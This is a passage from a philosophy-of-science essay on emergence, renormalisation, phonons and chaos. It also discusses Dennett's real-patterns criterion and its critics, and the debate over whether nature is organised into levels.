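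Anderson also points out that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity for thirty years before they managed it. Since they did eventually succeed, the example is evidence that the derivation was hard for people to find, not that the laws were insufficient. His view is therefore compatible with weak emergence.

Batterman has a different objection to reduction, which he illustrates with rainbows. We may need the sizes and shapes of the raindrops to explain why one rainbow has its particular bands. But rainbows look alike even when their raindrops differ, and to explain that we need to know why the differences don't matter. Similarly, if we derived an exponent near 1/3 for water and then for xenon, their agreement could still look like a coincidence. He writes that renormalisation and a related method "are not bottom-up derivational explanations". He also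 argues that renormalisation requires the distance over which molecules influence one another to become infinite, which can't happen in a real vessel.

*Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) addresses the problem that a magnet would need infinitely many atoms to have a perfectly sharp transition. With finitely many, its behaviour follows from a finite sum of smooth terms, so it must also be smooth. This once puzzled physicists so much that, according to a story Kadanoff repeats, a 1937 meeting in Amsterdam voted on whether statistical mechanics could describe liquids, and the vote split evenly.

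Butterfield answers that large finite systems come close enough to a sharp jump in magnetisation. For a single atom, the average magnetisation is tanh h, where h is the strength of the outside field relative to the temperature and tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. If N atoms always pointed the same way, their average magnetisation would be tanh(Nh). At h = 0.001, this is about 0.001 for one atom and almost exactly 1 for 10,000 locked atoms. The curve is smooth for any finite N, but for a magnet we can hold, nobody could distinguish it from a jump. We can deduce the perfectly sharp jump by letting N go to infinity, but Butterfield thinks only the steep, smooth version is physically real.

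The theory also predicts where the approximation fails. A thin film near its critical point behaves like a three-dimensional material until its correlated regions grow as wide as the film is thick, and then it starts to behave like a two-dimensional one. This is good evidence that the infinity is a mathematical convenience, since the film's actual thickness determines when we have to stop using it. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017) also reject the argument from infinity to irreducibility in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*.

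Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, thinks such replies overlook the most important assumption, that the fluid looks the same at every magnification. He explains this similarity by the behaviour of molecules. At the critical point, turning liquid into vapour takes no extra energy, and a tiny change in pressure produces an enormous change in volume. Nothing then limits the size of a bubble, so bubbles of all sizes form. They scatter light, which turns some clear fluids milky. Real bubbles can't be smaller than a molecule or larger than the vessel, but Franklin argues that the fluid only has to look the same over a wide range of sizes. He admits that the argument is difficult to make quantitative.

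Franklin would still keep the renormalisation explanation, because it is simpler than an account of any one fluid's molecules and applies to more systems. He denies only that it is independent of what the molecules do.

Butterfield and Franklin seem to be right that we can derive the irrelevance of detail from lower-level facts, but Batterman is right that the laws for one fluid are not enough. Even a complete account of what water molecules do wouldn't explain why xenon behaves the same way. To explain that, we have to compare many possible sets of forces, much as we had to compare many possible mornings to explain the traffic jam. Butterfield (2014), in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, accepts this and sees it as an extension of reduction. In his view, renormalisation covers a whole space of theories at once, so we can derive a feature they share instead of deriving each theory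 separately.

Kadanoff warns that we can rarely work out the microscopic laws from large-scale behaviour, because so many different microscopic laws lead to the same behaviour.

### Phonons and the choice of variables

Averaging and renormalisation both discard information. Sometimes a better description keeps all of it and only rearranges it. Suppose that two equal weights sit in a row between two walls, with identical springs joining each weight to the nearest wall and to the other weight. Let x₁ and x₂ be their distances from their resting places. Each weight pulls on the other, so we can't predict x₁ without x₂. But if we use the sum and the difference instead, the equations separate:

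- s = x₁ + x₂ oscillates as if it were one weight on one spring.
- d = x₁ − x₂ oscillates √3 times as fast, as if on a spring three times as stiff.

Now we can predict s without knowing d. If the weights start out moving together, d is zero and stays zero, so we can ignore half the description.

A crystal is like many weights joined by springs. Its atoms all affect their neighbours, but we can describe their motion as a combination of waves that hardly affect one another. In quantum mechanics, each wave can gain or lose energy only in fixed amounts, called phonons, which behave much like particles. A cold crystal has few phonons, and physicists can use them to predict how much heat the crystal needs per degree of warming. For crystals that don't conduct electricity, halving an already very low temperature cuts this amount to about an eighth, whatever the crystal is made of.

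Franklin and the philosopher Eleanor Knox have used phonons to argue that emergence doesn't require an infinite limit. Robertson and Wilson report that Knox also argues that a worthwhile level of description in physics depends on a useful change of variables. Phonons support her argument, because we can translate mathematically from atoms to waves and back without losing information, and the gain comes from seeing which quantities we can leave out. That gain also depends on temperature. As the crystal warms, the forces between atoms behave less like ideal springs and the phonons collide more often. When the crystal melts, this description stops working.

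### When a single detail matters

Small details matter in weather because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its state grow exponentially. If an error of a thousandth of a degree doubled every two days, it would reach one degree after 20 days. Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only 20 more days. In practice the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster.

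Given today's weather map, microscopic details are nearly irrelevant to tomorrow's temperature but not to next month's. They matter much less for the average temperature over thirty summers. Tiny differences in the air can determine whether lightning strikes dry grass on a particular Tuesday, but they have little effect on how many hot, dry weeks the region gets in a decade. So a macro description of a system can be autonomous for some questions and not for others, and we have to study the system to find out which.

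Radioactive decay shows that whether a microscopic detail matters can depend on how the parts are arranged. Many household smoke detectors contain a speck of americium in which about 37,000 atoms decay every second. By the 1/√N rule, this number fluctuates by only about half a per cent, which is steady enough for the detector to work, and no single decay matters. But Robertson and Wilson mention an atomic decay that sets off a nuclear explosion. If one uranium nucleus splits and releases neutrons that split two more, and this doubling continues, the 80th doubling splits about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. In a small lump of the same uranium, most neutrons escape before they hit another nucleus, so the chain dies out, and the half-life is enough to predict how much uranium will be left in a thousand years.

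## Are higher-level patterns and levels real, or only useful descriptions?

Someone could accept every prediction based on uranium's half-life and still insist that only the atoms are real, and that the half-life is just a convenient summary of what they do. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs are real or only useful descriptions. He defends a middle position, which he calls mild realism. Many philosophers assume instead that beliefs either exist in the way viruses do or don't exist at all.

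### Nine hundred dots

Dennett had a computer print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so a clean frame shows five black squares. He calls this pattern "bar code". The program also added random noise, in amounts that varied across the frames. One frame is almost perfect, two have 25 per cent noise, and one has so much that nobody can see the bars.

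Sending a frame of 900 black or white dots one by one takes 900 bits. We could instead describe the bars and list the exceptions, which takes fewer bits if there are few exceptions. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

The obvious way to list exceptions is to give the position of each wrong dot, which takes about 10 bits per dot, since 2¹⁰ is a little more than 900. Suppose that 25 per cent noise means that each dot has a 25 per cent chance of being the wrong colour. A frame would then have about 225 wrong dots, and listing their positions would take 2,250 bits, far more than sending the whole frame. But there are better codes. If each dot is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the best code for the exceptions needs on average

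900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list their positions | Bits with the best code | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

Describing the bars themselves also takes the same few bits each time. So at 25 per cent noise the bars are still real by Dennett's criterion, but only because he counts the best description rather than the most obvious one. At 50 per cent, mentioning the bars makes the description slightly longer than the dot-by-dot list.

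The program started from the same bars in every frame, even the one where they are invisible, but Dennett doubts that it makes sense to speak of an indiscernible pattern in that frame. He also made frames by a nearly opposite process, in which there were never any clean bars. The program scattered black dots most densely around five positions, then repeatedly changed each small group of neighbouring dots to the colour most of them already had. This sharpened the blurred edges until the result looked much like bar code. He thinks it can be reasonable to describe these frames as bar code too, even if we know how they were made.

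A pattern can be real even if it is hard to see. If we write the dots in hexadecimal, which replaces every four binary digits with one symbol, ten black dots followed by ten white ones become FFC00. With some noise added, most people would see only a jumble of letters and numbers, but the frame still contains the same information, so a shorter description still exists.

Dennett allows our interests to determine which real pattern we use. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the colour of the next dot. Suppose Jones uses the plain bars and is wrong 25 per cent of the time, while Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. If they bet £1 at even odds on each of 900 dots, Jones should gain £450 and Brown £810. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones can bet on 1,800 dots in the same time and gain £900. The greater accuracy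 of Brown's pattern doesn't make Jones's pattern unreal.

### From chess to beliefs

Dennett then turns to the Game of Life. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict what happens when they meet without calculating each cell's state, as long as no debris gets in the way. He imagines a Life pattern large enough to run a chess program. It would need roughly ten trillion cells, and at one millimetre per cell the screen would be about three kilometres wide.

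We could predict what this pattern will do in three ways, which Dennett calls stances. From the physical stance, we apply the rule to every cell. From the design stance, we assume that the pattern is a working computer and follow its program. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a player who knows the position and wants to win, and we expect it to make a good move. The intentional prediction is riskier, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the pattern. But a chess player could make that prediction in her head, whereas the physical prediction requires updating trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times.

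Higher-level descriptions save just as much work when we predict what people will do. If you throw a brick at someone, you can expect them to duck, because they will see it coming and don't want it to hit them. Nobody could make that prediction by following the light from the brick to the eye and then every signal from the eye to the muscles.

Dennett holds that beliefs can still have effects if they are patterns of this sort. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the sign's meaning will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. We can test this by swapping signs, so the meaning makes a difference in the interventionist sense.

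Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if the same pattern also appeared, more clearly, as structures in the brain. Dennett replies with his second set of frames, which show that a process without sharp edges can produce a pattern that has them. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett accepts that a neural description would predict more, but it might be almost as long as a list of everything the neurons do. He also rejects the view that beliefs are only a popular way of talking, because astrology is popular too, yet nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns, only by selling them.

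Dennett thinks that when two people interpret someone differently but both predict her behaviour well, there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Many realists would reject this consequence of his view. Suppose that Jones and Brown both predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella well over many years, but disagree about some of her beliefs, and only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can count it as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner.

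His criterion alone doesn't support that conclusion. Two different descriptions can both compress the record of what Ella did, so both patterns are real. Whether anything in her brain favours one interpretation is a separate question, and we would have to study brains to answer it.

### Shorter in which language?

A description's length depends on the language we write it in. Dennett considers a language that names the sixth frame "F", which is much shorter than 900 bits. He answers that the language must be able to describe any frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so most of their names would have to be about 900 bits long.

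There are fewer than 2⁸⁸⁰ descriptions shorter than 880 bits, and each can specify only one frame. So in any language, fewer than one frame in a million has a description that saves more than 20 bits. If we choose the language before we see the frame, a saving of well over 100 bits is very unlikely to be an accident. Any general-purpose programming language can emulate any other using a translation program of fixed length. The choice between two such languages therefore hardly matters for large amounts of data, but it can matter for a single frame, because the translation program might be longer than 900 bits.

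Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, uses the string 0110111001101110 as an example. He scores a description by adding its length to the number of digits it gets wrong, so each error counts as one bit. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but recovering the exact string would also require saying which digits are wrong, and picking out one of 16 positions takes 4 bits. The table shows both ways of counting. Gładziejewski discusses the first three descriptions but not the fourth.

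| Description | Length | Errors | Total at 1 bit per error | Total at 4 bits per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 | 42 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| List all 16 digits | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Repeat 01101110 twice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If correcting each error takes one bit, the first two descriptions, with their corrections included, are both shorter than the full list, but if it takes four bits, neither is. The fourth description is shorter in both cases because it reproduces the string exactly and needs no corrections. The choice of code can therefore decide whether a rough pattern counts as real, but it matters much less for an accurate one.

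Gładziejewski also distinguishes whether a description shortens the data from which short description we should use. The first is a mathematical fact, while the second depends on how much error we can tolerate and how much work we can do.

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposes a different test in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). As the Santa Fe Institute summarises it, the more complex the interpretation we need to find a pattern, the less real the pattern is likely to be. For example, we can see a face in almost any cloud if we ignore enough of it. The warm stone that supposedly plays the Game of Life does badly on this test, because interpreting it this way requires a separate label for each of 1,103 steps.

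This test can also settle cases that Dennett's criterion leaves open. Two calculators might always give the same answers but work them out by different methods. A record of the sums and answers compresses equally well whichever method we attribute to each machine. To find out which method a calculator uses, we have to match its internal states to the steps of a method, and the match should be simple if we have the right method.

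### Are there too many real patterns?

Dennett applied his criterion to beliefs, not to physical things. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross extended it to everything. Ladyman explains in *Patterns All The Way Up* that, on their view, to exist is to be a real pattern, one we need to predict and explain how the world behaves. They don't assume that there is a bottom level made of something other than patterns. What exists also depends on scale. A few molecules in a huge empty space are still molecules, but they don't make up a gas with a pressure.

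Physics has a similar problem because its theories describe different things, such as particles at one scale and continuous fluids at another. Wallace (2024) argues in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* that the idea of real patterns solves only part of this problem. For the rest, he relies on the idea that a theory's mathematical structure comes before its list of objects.

Ladyman and Ross make Dennett's criterion stricter. For them, a real pattern must be projectable, meaning that it also holds in data beyond those in which we found it. There must also be no more economical pattern that supports the same predictions.

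McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that the second requirement allows at most one real pattern in any set of data, when there are often several. His example is the height of the sea surface, which is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth spins. It is also some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the Earth's mass is unevenly spread. Tides, winds and currents add smaller patterns. Each pattern has its own cause, and oceanographers treat all of them as real.

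McAllister concludes that every pattern is real. Any set of measurements can be written as any pattern we choose plus a remainder. The world caused the measurements, so he argues that something in the world must have caused each component. This doesn't follow. Seven apples in a bowl equal a hundred apples minus ninety-three, but they aren't evidence that anyone put in a hundred and took out ninety-three. If we choose a pattern arbitrarily, the remainder cancels it, and neither needs to have been caused by anything in the world.

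He has a better argument against using compression alone. Other causes can hide a pattern that has a real cause, and the shortest description of the data may then leave it out. Dennett's noisiest frame is an example, because the program that produced it started from bars. We can learn about a set of data from compression, but we need further evidence to learn about its causes.

Ladyman offers a suitable requirement, which he calls triangulation. Scientists accept that something exists when it shows up in independent kinds of evidence. The physicist Jean Perrin helped convince the last doubters that atoms exist by showing that very different methods of counting them gave matching results. Geologists first proposed moving plates to explain rocks and fossils, and accepted them after also studying magnetism on the ocean floor. Ladyman notes that gliders are a poor model here because we can find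 them only in the record of the cells, whereas temperature shows up in many different ways.

McAllister also thinks that any cut-off for projectability must be arbitrary, because every pattern fits new data with some amount of noise. But for black and white dots, at least, there is a natural cut-off. A pattern that gets half the dots wrong doesn't help us predict the next one, while a pattern with fewer errors does. Patterns above that point can be more or less useful without all patterns being equally real.

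Philosophers can invent absurd patterns that pass the formal tests. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, replies that this objection misunderstands the purpose of a bare definition, which was never meant to settle which particular patterns to accept. That seems reasonable, since the total of two dice is odd when exactly one die is odd, and this is a real pattern even if nobody has a use for it.

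### Is weak emergence only in the mind?

A pattern can be real because it has a short description and still be weakly emergent, in Bedau's sense, because it has no short derivation. For example, the R-pentomino's final debris is easy to list, but as far as anyone knows, we can find out what it is only by running the pattern.

Bedau's definition mentions derivation, so it can look like a definition of what people find difficult. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau 2008) examines three reasons for thinking so. The first is that weak emergence involves no new causal powers, so it may seem to be only about our knowledge. The second is that we may call something emergent just because we haven't found the simple explanation. The third is that an explanation might be complex only for creatures like us.

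He answers that weak emergence is a feature of the network of small causes itself. In some systems, the only way to explain the outcome is to follow those causes from one to the next, which he calls "crawling the causal web". The network would have this structure even if nobody studied it. This answers the first reason, because a tangled network of ordinary causes is as real as a simple one. It also partly answers the second, because we can be wrong about whether a shortcut exists, which would be impossible if emergence were only a report of our ignorance. The third is harder to dismiss completely, because the number of steps in a derivation depends partly on the language used, just as the length of a description does.

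Some macro descriptions are only a convenience, as when ten colleagues are late for ten unrelated reasons, but robust regularities are more than that. Bedau mentions Thomas Schelling's simple models of segregated neighbourhoods, in which people know their neighbours' social class and prefer to live near others of their own class. Segregation appears even though the models leave out almost everything else about real neighbourhoods. If real neighbourhoods work this way, it is a fact about them that their segregation doesn't depend on the omitted details. Researchers can also check part of the explanation directly by finding out whether people know their neighbours' social class.

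### Doubts about levels

Someone can believe that patterns are real and still doubt that they come in levels. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed the best-known system of levels in 1958. It runs from elementary particles through atoms, molecules, cells and multicellular organisms to social groups, and the things at each higher level are made of things from the level below.

Few philosophers now accept the ladder. Kim pointed out that plants are neither higher nor lower than animals. Ladyman adds that some organisms are single cells, that molecules range from the microscopic to the macroscopic, and that physicists study everything from quarks to clusters of galaxies. Robertson and Wilson object that the ladder emphasizes what things are made of over how their parts interact, though an atom gets nearly all its interesting properties from those interactions.

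Some philosophers have more general doubts about levels. Markus Eronen argued in 2015 that we should replace talk of levels with two clearer ideas, scale and composition, and say only that one thing is larger than another or is part of it. Mazviita Chirimuuta warns against assuming that levels in our models are also levels in the world. For example, someone could wrongly infer from Marr's three questions about a cash register that the register itself consists of three layers.

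Angela Potochnik goes further and would drop the framework. In a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection, she argues that different explanations of the same thing usually cite different causes, rather than the same cause in more or less detail. Biologists who want to know why Harris's sparrows vary in colour may study how each type's success depends on how common it is, or how the environment affects a growing bird. Neither factor is made of the other, so neither is clearly at a higher level. She adds that explanations often can't be ranked by generality either, because each leaves out different details and so applies to a different range of cases.

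The bushfire example supports Potochnik's view. Lightning and climate change are separate factors, and calling them explanations at different levels makes them sound like two views of one thing. But a gas's temperature and the average energy of its molecules are one thing described in less and more detail. Potochnik thinks such cases are rare among the explanations scientists give. Even if she is right, the exclusion argument and the question of whether physics explains everything are about these cases.

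Potochnik (2021), in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, objects to levels of organisation because repairing the idea has drawbacks, whether we make it more precise or keep it as a rough guide with exceptions. *Defending Levels* replies that abandoning levels is an over-reaction, and recommends asking each time what we are ordering, by what relation, and what determines a thing's place in the order. *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* would keep the word only for specific, narrow uses. These two proposals may not differ much in practice, since a use for which we can answer those questions will often be narrow enough to keep under the second proposal.

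List avoids many of the objections because his levels contain facts rather than things and don't have to form a single ranking. This answers Kim's example of plants and animals, but Potochnik could reply that if most pairs of explanations are unranked, we learn little about them from the system.

Robertson and Wilson define levels as classes of answers to "why" questions, so levels don't have to match sizes or parts. They leave open whether these classes reflect divisions in the world. They admit that such a flexible idea could become empty if explanations can combine factors from any level. They also consider the proposal that scientists simply use many models, without levels, and think it is easy to exaggerate the difference between this view and their own. In their view, levels add a commitment to some connection between the models.

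That commitment is worth keeping even if we drop the word "level". We can translate between two models of a gas, test them against each other and find out which details make a difference without ranking one model above the other. We would have to give up claims that depend on a general ranking, such as the rule that causes and effects must be at the same level. We could still explain the bushfire by citing the lightning and the changing climate, and describe the lightning molecule by molecule if needed, without settling whether climate is at a higher level than weather.
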